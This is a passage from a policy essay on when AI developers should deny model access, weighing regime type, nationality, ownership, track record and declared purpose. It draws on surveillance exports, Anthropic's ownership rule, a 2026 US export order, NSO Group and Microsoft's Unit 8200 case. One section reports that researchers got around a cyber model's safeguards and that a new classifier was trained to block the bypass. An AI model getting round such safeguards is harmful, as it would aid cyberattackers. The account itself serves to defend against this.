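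Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. The lower figure, from the simplest version of the analysis, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The economists found no such rise in the years before unrest, in mature democracies, in imports of other advanced technology, or in surveillance AI bought from the United States. Their measure of unrest, drawn from news reports, includes demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

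The same four economists had already studied facial recognition within China in *AI-tocracy* (The Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2023). They matched records of local unrest with government contracts for the technology. Local authorities bought more of it after unrest, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won police contracts also developed more products and became more likely to export. An autocratic customer can therefore misuse a technology and also provide money and data that help the supplier improve it.

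### From buying to repression

Beraja and colleagues found that, among autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest saw a larger decline in the fairness and openness of their elections, while mature democracies that imported it did not. They looked at elections because governments that buy cameras during unrest could have a legitimate purpose, such as catching looters.

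The economists think the camera purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten its control, so they do not conclude that the cameras caused the decline. They found that such governments also bought more Chinese weapons at the same time. If this explanation is right, refusing to sell them cameras might not have protected the elections. The seller's nationality may not matter much either. When autocracies and weak democracies bought from the United States during unrest, the estimated decline was slightly larger than for purchases from China, though much less certain.

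Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in nine.

*AI-tocracy* comes closer to showing cause and effect, but it covers only one country and cannot show that a democracy would have used the same cameras differently. Both studies concern a tool made to identify people. A language model has thousands of ordinary uses, so buying one is weaker evidence of what a government intends. For propaganda, autonomous weapons and strategic advice, the case for refusing autocracies still rests on arguments like Amodei's.

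### Democracies as customers

Democracies also buy mass surveillance. The finding that their elections did not suffer offers only limited reassurance, because elections do little to protect people who cannot vote in them. In January 2026, The Decoder reported criticism of Anthropic for its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Microsoft's dispute over an Israeli military unit also involved surveillance by a state that V-Dem classes as a democracy.

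Amodei accepts that democracies need limits. He regards mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda as illegitimate under any government. He also doubts that existing law is enough, because the US government could probably record every public conversation without violating the Constitution, and AI could now transcribe them all and work out each speaker's loyalties. He proposes prohibiting certain uses, a restriction based on what the AI is used for that has little to do with regime type.

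A democracy can also decline after a developer has granted it access. The United States is the most awkward example. According to Nord and colleagues, it lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in more than 50 years. The legislature's power to restrain the president fell by a third that year, while elections were largely unaffected. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year drop in the Liberal Democracy Index than the United States, five of them after military coups.

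An index would alert a developer to such a change late. V-Dem published its scores for 2025 in March 2026, and it counts a country as becoming more autocratic only after small yearly declines add up to a substantial one. Changes in one measure also match changes in another only loosely. Beraja and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between the Polity index and a separate measure of election quality, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and only 0.18 within individual countries over time. A contract could instead let the developer suspend service after a specific event, such as a cancelled election or a government's refusal to obey its highest court. This would work only for hosted access, and an American developer probably could not enforce such a clause against its own government.

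### Harmless people under autocracies

About six billion people, 74% of the world's population, live in countries that V-Dem classifies as autocracies. Most of them have no part in repression, and some are its victims. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's use of AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he hoped that dissidents everywhere would carry an AI as skilled at undermining dictators as Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. That hope is hard to reconcile with refusing service to everyone in an autocracy.

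Under the decision rule from the previous section, whether refusal is worthwhile depends heavily on who the customer is. Suppose again that half of refusals keep someone out and that half of those kept out find a substitute. If one user in 10,000 in an autocracy would use the model for repression, refusing the whole country is worthwhile only if the average misuser does about 40,000 times as much harm as each harmless person loses. For a political police force with an even chance of misusing the model, the threshold is only 4 times. These probabilities are invented, but a police force of this kind is surely much more likely to misuse the model than a member of the general public.

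The main objection to serving an autocracy's public while refusing its government is that the government can compel citizens to share what they have. This concern is serious for a large company that uses a model heavily, but much smaller for a student with an ordinary account, whose use the host can limit. Amodei's proposals for China concentrate on chips and data centres, which would add far more to a government's power than a student's account.

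### Gulf money and data centres

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar are closed autocracies in V-Dem's scheme, but both have close ties to American AI companies. In May 2025, the UAE and US presidents attended the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centres, starting with 1 gigawatt, which would make it the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, would lead the work with American partners. A week later, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate.

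The project then faced a danger unrelated to how the UAE treats its citizens. In September 2026, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, reported that the UAE was revising its plans because the Iran war had raised doubts about where and how to build critical infrastructure. OpenAI has nevertheless deepened its involvement. On 3 November, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that the company had signed agreements in Abu Dhabi that included public-sector uses of AI. Funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

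Anthropic has been more openly uneasy about the Gulf but has taken its money. Amodei told staff in a memo, leaked in July 2025, that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He wrote that he disliked enriching dictators but thought it very hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has since invested in Anthropic more than once, most recently in a $65 billion round, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* put the resulting gain for MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, at $20 billion and noted that MGX had also backed rival AI developers.

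In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) asked how Anthropic could warn against authoritarian AI while Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. One answer is that an investor isn't a deployer. Abu Dhabi's shares, held through MGX, entitle it to part of Anthropic's value but don't by themselves give its police access to a model. Still, the investment gives Anthropic a reason to avoid offending Abu Dhabi, and outsiders have to trust that this wouldn't affect its decision if an Emirati security agency applied for access. A developer that refuses customers by regime type while raising capital from autocracies weakens its claim to be acting on principle.

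Hosting a data centre gives a government more leverage than owning shares does, because the machines are within its reach. In the January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that such governments could in principle seize the data centres and use the AI running there for their own ends. He considered this less dangerous than a country developing its own frontier models, and thought data centres controlled by companies from democracies could help somewhat in the competition with China. On balance, he advised caution about very large data centres where the rule of law is weak. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that democracies pool their land, electricity and capital to build the infrastructure. It calculates that differences in land and labour costs have little effect on a project's overall economics, because most of the expense is computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere.

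OpenAI's public-sector agreements in Abu Dhabi test the criterion most directly, because an autocratic government is itself the deployer. Regime type is a good reason to ask which agency will use the model and what for. If a police or intelligence service wants to use it to identify or track people, the evidence from facial recognition supports refusal, at least until the service can show that someone independent checks its work. That evidence gives almost no reason to refuse a health ministry that wants to schedule appointments, and no reason to trust a police force merely because it works for a democracy.

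## Nationality and ownership as grounds for refusal

Developers and governments rarely test for regime type directly. They use an internet address to check the user's location, a passport to check citizenship, or a share register to check who owns the user's company. The same applicant can pass one of these tests and fail another.

| Applicant | Location test (blocks China) | Citizenship test (admits US citizens and permanent residents) | Ownership test (blocks majority-Chinese companies) |
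|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese doctoral student in Boston | Admits | Refuses | Admits |
| American consultant working for herself in Shanghai | Refuses | Admits | Admits |
| French security engineer at a hospital in Lyon | Admits | Refuses | Admits |
| Singaporean accountant at a Singapore firm with a Chinese parent | Admits | Refuses | Refuses |
| American extortionist in Ohio | Admits | Admits | Admits |

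The location and ownership tests fit fairly well with the worry that an authoritarian state will compel people to share what they have. Anyone in China is within reach of its police, and a Chinese parent company can give orders to a subsidiary in Singapore. The Chinese government has a weaker hold on the student in Boston, though it can put pressure on her family at home.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

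Anthropic's terms of service already barred use in certain regions, but companies from those regions kept accessing Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic introduced an ownership test in September 2025 to stop this. The rule covers any organisation whose ownership structure puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Claude is not available. Direct or indirect ownership of more than 50% is only one example of such control.

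Besides the fear of compulsion, Anthropic gave two other reasons. Subsidiaries might build applications that end up serving hostile militaries and intelligence services, or use distillation to improve their own models and compete with American and allied technology companies. The second reason would justify refusing even a Chinese company with a clean record, and acting on it also protects Anthropic's own business.

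An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), which described the rule as the first such limit by an American AI company. Anthropic could afford the loss, since it announced that week that it had raised $13 billion and had more than 300,000 business customers, RTÉ reported. The estimate is a poor measure of what the refused customers lost, because they no longer paid Anthropic and could buy another model.

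Suppose the Shanghai company owns all of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of the Rotterdam video-software firm from the first section. The rule covers the firm because indirect ownership counts. If the Shanghai company instead owns 70% of the holding company, which owns 70% of the firm, the answer depends on how indirect ownership is calculated. Multiplying the two stakes gives 49%, just under the threshold, but each company holds a controlling majority of the next. Anthropic's announcement does not specify a method, though its broader wording about control probably covers this case.

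Suppose the Shanghai company owns 45% of the Rotterdam firm directly, and no other shareholder has more than 5%. The Shanghai company could probably choose the directors, but the 50% threshold would not cover the Rotterdam firm. The wording about control could still apply, but Anthropic would have to find out how the shareholders vote, which a share register doesn't show. The threshold also doesn't cover a firm that a Beijing investor owns personally, since he is not a company. Any threshold is useful only if the developer can identify the owners, which is difficult when companies such as Ant Financial reach Claude through cloud providers, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reported.

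The US government uses a different test. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers controls on dual-use exports, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply the chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Customers that use less than a minimum amount of computing power do not trigger the requirement.

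Another BIS rule extends controls on listed organisations to their affiliates. It would block fewer harmless companies than a rule covering a whole country, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to its notice *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

### Eighteen days in June

The US government applied a much broader test in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only cyber defence programme. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. An official told Axios that the government asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when this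 failed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before the company could provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg story in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order therefore restricted access by location for people abroad and by citizenship for people in the United States. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so a Chinese citizen with a green card could have kept access while a Canadian on a work visa lost it.

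The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone that night but kept its other models available.

Sorting users by nationality would also have been hard for Anthropic's business customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to find every internal tool and automated workflow that could call the models, then work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach them. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since inspectors can track goods by serial number. But a hosted model has a chokepoint in its server, and Anthropic cut off access there in an evening, though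 it had no way to let only Americans through.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws. It later reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

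Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outside experts largely agreed with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos of Stanford University, who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The government has not published its evidence, so it may have known of something worse. On the public evidence, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, because they could have found the same flaws with a Chinese model.

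The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Access to Mythos 5 now depended on a person's employer and hardly at all on citizenship, so a Canadian engineer at a listed company could use it but, in practice, an American at an unlisted one could not.

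On 30 June, the government lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with officials on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The change applied to every Fable 5 user, whatever their nationality. The fault was in the model's safeguards, and Anthropic could repair it without knowing who the users were. An official had said on 12 June that the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The shutdown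 may have given the government some time to do that, but it took the models away from everyone. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for such problems.

### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from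 a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country.

The restriction on foreigners inside the United States relied on the idea of a deemed export. A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is legally deemed to have exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, giving a French engineer in San Francisco a copy of controlled model weights could count as an export to France.

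It is much less clear that someone who only uses Claude receives an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Its advisory opinions since 2009 have also treated cloud services as outside its authority, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Lutnick's letter defined an export as "the sending or taking of the model out of the United States", and a hosted model does not move when someone uses it.

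Congress has acted as though BIS lacks this power. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS reads the House text as broad enough to cover hosted software, which would give BIS clear authority over access to AI models, while the Senate text covers only rented computing infrastructure.

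The government's best argument is probably that letting a foreign laboratory train on a model's answers, known as distillation, is a little like handing over the model. Anthropic itself has complained of distillation by Chinese laboratories. Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. This reply is convincing for someone who asks a few questions and weaker for a laboratory that sends millions of requests to copy the model, but the order did not distinguish between them.

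A second theory is that some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This could support a control on those answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole. A control on the weights alone would have the firmest legal basis, but it would hardly affect customers. It would fall mainly on Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the fault.

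Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the order on 23 June. Its product depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful. The November rule on chips also formally removed the export-control category that the Biden administration had created for model weights.

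The government may have based its order on nationality only because of the law available to it. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it wanted the models withdrawn for everybody, since it reportedly asked for that first, but had no ready power to stop Americans using an American product at home. It could restrict foreigners' access under export control law, so the order applied to them. If he is right, officials had judged the models themselves unsafe and restricted who could use them because they had no better option.

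### What allies lost

At the end of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that it would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing. ENISA was to be the first EU agency with access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). After Lutnick's order, ENISA learned that it could no longer have access, Techzine reported. Some organisations already in the programme kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version that the order did not mention. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the new models while it was evaluating them.

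French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left treated the order as a warning about dependence on American technology. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". Christakis rejects that description because Americans lost access to the models too. He also thinks Europeans would be unwise to conclude that they are better off without such models, because banks and hospitals need them to find flaws before attackers do. But he accepts that one government's decision removed an important capability from the whole world at short notice.

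His argument is convincing about the shutdown, but access was restored unevenly. Selected American organisations regained Mythos 5 after two weeks. ENISA began testing it about three months late, for defensive use only and without the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The British institute also lacked the newer version. Washington was not the only cause of ENISA's delay, since the agency and Anthropic spent months negotiating the scope of its access. Still, an agency that protects European networks, and that nobody had accused of wrongdoing, waited longer than American companies did.

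### How many people each test gets wrong

No one has published a count of the harmless people each test refuses or the harmful ones it admits, but a rough calculation is possible for the June order. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose 240 million of them were foreign, and 3,000 of those worked for hostile intelligence services. A perfectly enforced order would then refuse about 80,000 harmless people for each intelligence worker. If half the refusals work and half of those kept out find a substitute, as in the earlier examples, the average intelligence worker would have to do 320,000 times as much harm as the order does to each harmless person for the order to prevent as much harm as it causes.

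That does not rule out the order, because most people could use another Claude model in the meantime, so the average loss might be only $20 each. The threshold would then be $6.4 million of damage per intelligence worker, which a successful attack on a power grid could easily exceed. A better objection is that a narrower order could have stopped nearly as many of the 3,000. Anthropic already refused customers in China and companies under Chinese control, so most of the additional people the order excluded were elsewhere, many of them in allied countries. Intelligence officers who had evaded those rules might well have evaded the order too.

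The order also left American criminals outside its scope, and Christakis complains that it did so while refusing allied defenders. If foreigners and Americans are equally likely to misuse a model, a citizenship test blocks the same share of legitimate use as of misuse. It does better only against threats that come mainly from abroad, such as espionage, and even then it does not distinguish Canadians from Russians.

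A location test that blocks China excludes more than a billion people, including dissidents, but allows a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. An ownership test excludes far fewer people, and they work for organisations that may have the money and engineers to distil a model or build a military application. It is therefore the best of the three tests against a state that works through companies, although it wrongly excludes any Chinese-owned firm that only wants help with accounting. It also misses influence exercised without a majority stake. Semafor reported that American officials worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company.

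The November rule on chips suggests a way to refuse fewer harmless companies. A developer could apply its ownership test only to customers above a certain volume of use, since a small account is of little value for distillation or running a surveillance system. It would have to watch for large customers that split their use among many small accounts. The accountant in Singapore could keep her access, and the developer could focus on finding out who owns the few companies that send it millions of requests.

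## Track record and declared purpose as grounds for access

The Rotterdam video-software firm passes a purpose test because it wants to use the model for hospital maintenance records. It probably fails a track-record test, though, because it kept supplying police who had used its tool to identify peaceful demonstrators. Both results depend on how the developer defines each test.

### What each test has to specify

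A track-record test is usable only if it specifies whose conduct counts, what period it covers, what proof it requires, and how an applicant can clear a bad record.

The past conduct of the organisation that will use the model matters most, along with that of anyone who can order it to share access or results. The record of the people who run the organisation matters too, since a company can dissolve and register again under a new name. Looking back over a fixed period, such as five years, is an easy rule to apply, but abuses by an intelligence service may take longer than that to come to light. Court judgments are good proof but arrive late, and forensic traces on a victim's phone can be nearly as strong. A newspaper report is a good reason to ask questions, and perhaps to pause access, but if a developer refused applicants on press reports alone, their rivals could easily get them refused.

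US law already has a model for restoring access after abuse. The Leahy law bars the US government from assisting a unit of a foreign security force if there is credible information that the unit committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture. Assistance can resume once the foreign government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice. A developer could ask for similar evidence, such as dismissals, compensation for victims or a court's approval of each search.

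A bad record is much more informative than a clean one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 police agencies would misuse a model, and that past abuse has come to light at 60 of those 100 and at 54 of the other 900. Then 53% of the 114 agencies with a known record of abuse would misuse the model, compared with 4.5% of the 886 without one. If rates of evasion and substitution are the same as before, the decision rule favors refusing all 1,000 agencies when the average misuser does at least 36 times as much harm as each harmless agency loses. That threshold falls to 3.6 times for agencies with a bad record and rises to about 85 times for the rest. But if abuse had come to light at only 20 of the 100 misusers, 8.6% of the agencies with clean records would misuse the model, close to the 10% in the whole group. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a clean record means little where abuse is easy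 to hide.

Under a purpose test, applicants declare what they will do with the model. Lying on the application is easy, so the declaration is most useful later, when a host can compare it with the customer's requests and close the account if they don't match. This works best when the declared purpose is narrow. A host can easily notice that a hospital scheduling tool has started translating intercepted phone calls, but almost any request could fit under "security research".

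A new company has no track record to assess. Refusing access to all such companies would protect established firms from competition, but treating them as if they had clean records would encourage abusers to set up shell companies. The best course is probably to accept the company's declared purpose, grant it limited access, and monitor it while it builds a record.

After a change of government, a ministry's track record may reflect the decisions of people who have left. Poland's prosecutor general reported in 2024 that the country's services had used Pegasus, a tool for hacking phones, on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Opposition politicians were among the targets. By the time of the report, a new government had taken office and parliament was investigating. A developer deciding then whether to give a Polish security agency access to a model should have asked whether the surveillance law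 had changed and whether the same officers were still in charge. A new minister is weak evidence on either point. If the agency wanted the model only for payroll, that purpose would matter more than its track record.

The last case is a good unit inside an abusive force, such as a team that investigates child abuse in a police service whose intelligence branch hacks journalists. A developer that judges the whole force would deny the team a useful tool, but one that judges only the team assumes that nobody can order it to run searches for the intelligence branch. The developer could give the team access if it names its members, keeps its account separate and accepts monitoring. The developer could not enforce any of these conditions on a downloaded copy of the model.

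### NSO Group and its customers

NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus, has screened its customers by record and purpose for years. Its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) reported 60 customers in 40 countries, all of them state agencies. Their contracts limited Pegasus to investigating terrorism and serious crime, and someone independent of the user, such as a court, had to authorise its use. The company had ruled out sales to more than 55 countries over concerns such as human rights and corruption, and turned down more than $300 million of business. The Jerusalem Post reported that NSO rejected about 15% of potential new Pegasus deals between May 2020 and April 2021 on human rights grounds.

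The abuses continued anyway. Researchers at Amnesty International, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and elsewhere documented dozens of cases in which NSO's government customers hacked journalists, dissidents and human rights defenders, according to TechCrunch's *Spyware maker NSO Group confirms acquisition by US investors*. Some of the cases were in Hungary, an EU member. Amnesty also found that someone had used Pegasus against Serbian journalists as late as February 2025, according to TechNadu's *Spyware Vendor's Pall Mall Claims Trigger Civil Society Backlash*.

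NSO Group said in 2021 that less than 0.5% of its customers' uses of Pegasus over three years had led to allegations of misuse. That is a poor measure of abuse, because most people whose phones a government hacks never find out and so never complain. Even at face value, a rate of 0.5% would mean 50 alleged misuses in every 10,000 uses.

NSO couldn't do much better, because it didn't know whom its customers were targeting. It could examine a customer's use only after suspicion arose, and only with access the contract required the customer to give. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) still described the company as having no real-time view of the people under investigation. Outsiders found the abuses by examining victims' phones. An AI developer that hosts its own model can see far more than NSO could, but one that installs a model on an intelligence agency's machines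 could see about as little as NSO did.

Exposure had consequences for NSO. SpyLedger's *Mercenary spyware* records that the US Commerce Department put the company on its export-control Entity List on 4 November 2021. NSO later said that it had suspended or terminated six government customers in 2022 and 2023, which cost it $57 million in revenue. In 2024 it opened three investigations, dropped one customer, and required another to accept human rights training and monitoring, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*. NSO did not name any of these customers, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had dropped the worst ones.

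NSO is now trying to clear its record. Tech Policy Press reported that American investors have bought the company, its chief executive stepped down in early 2026, and it has distanced itself from its former owners and managers. These changes don't meet the standard of the Leahy law, because new owners do nothing for the people whose phones NSO's customers hacked. Amnesty International made a similar complaint about an earlier attempt by the company to improve its reputation, in *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"*.

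### The EU's rules on surveillance exports

During and after the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and campaigners found that European companies had supplied surveillance equipment to governments such as Muammar Gaddafi's in Libya. Export controls at the time applied mainly to listed products, so a company could legally sell a surveillance system that had not yet been listed.

The EU changed this in its 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, which took effect that September. Under Article 5, a national authority can require a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance product if the product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such an intention through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The test is about purpose, but the buyer's record is often the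 best evidence of the buyer's purpose, so the European Commission advises exporters in its October 2024 guidelines to look into the end user as well as the product.

An exporter has a duty to notify only if it is aware of the intended misuse. Under the guidelines, awareness means positive knowledge, so knowing that misuse is possible is not enough, though exporters are also expected to make enquiries. An exporter that asks few questions may still be able to say that it did not know.

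National governments issue the licences, and they may want the sale. In November 2021, two months after the regulation took effect, Greece licensed Intellexa to export its Predator spyware, a rival to Pegasus, to Madagascar, a country with a history of repression. The New York Times reported this a year later. A purpose test was in force, but officials applied it leniently and in private, and it took reporters to uncover the decision. The United States put Intellexa on its Entity List in 2023.

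The regulation would rarely apply to a language model. It defines cyber-surveillance items as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunication systems, and a general-purpose model is not designed for that. But a deployer could turn the model into a surveillance product, and that product might need a licence.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In May 2025, after protests from employees, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines. On 6 August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, much of it in the Netherlands.

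Microsoft had known for years that a unit of the Israeli defence ministry was a customer, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had met the unit's commander in 2021. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store. The company commissioned an outside law firm to investigate, and the investigators found support for parts of the reporting. They examined Microsoft's business records, such as accounts and emails, but did not open the customer's files. On 25 September, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services the unit used, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

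Microsoft acted on what one unit had done and kept supplying the rest of the Israeli military, including with cybersecurity services. This is more precise than refusing a whole country, but it depends on the other customers not doing the same work for the unit. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft ended its own involvement but probably did little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded.

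The case also shows that a supplier can learn a lot about a customer without reading its files. Microsoft could have examined the same records before the newspapers did. The volume of storage alone would have been a reason to ask an intelligence agency what it was keeping. For customers with powers of arrest or surveillance, a developer could decide in advance what kinds of usage would prompt such questions.

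### How trusted access works

AI developers that run trusted access programmes also ask about purpose and record, but they mostly check whether applicants are genuine professionals. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, its cybersecurity scheme, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company looks at who is asking because a request to find flaws in code rarely reveals the intent behind it. OpenAI launched Daybreak in May and added two tiers, Blue and Red, in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

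Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview by invitation, through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations looking for flaws in important software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, working in fields such as power, water and healthcare. The company chose organisations whose software would be catastrophic if compromised, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It therefore selected them mainly for how much they had to protect, which is a very large B in the decision rule. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new participants, so outsiders could not judge how well it had applied its criterion.

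Anthropic now also takes applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | What the developer considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, such as malware analysis and testing repairs | Adults, businesses, governments | Identity, risk, intended use, and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely |
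| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced security testing and research into flaws | Organisations only | The same factors, with separate approval |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Defensive work, including confirming and ranking flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Organisations, up to 75 users | Accreditation, published work or test reports, plus security controls |
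| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and why the tier below is not enough |

An administrator starts an application to Anthropic by verifying the organisation and describing its security work. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A company's internal team must show that the company runs a security programme, that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and that the team is competent. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

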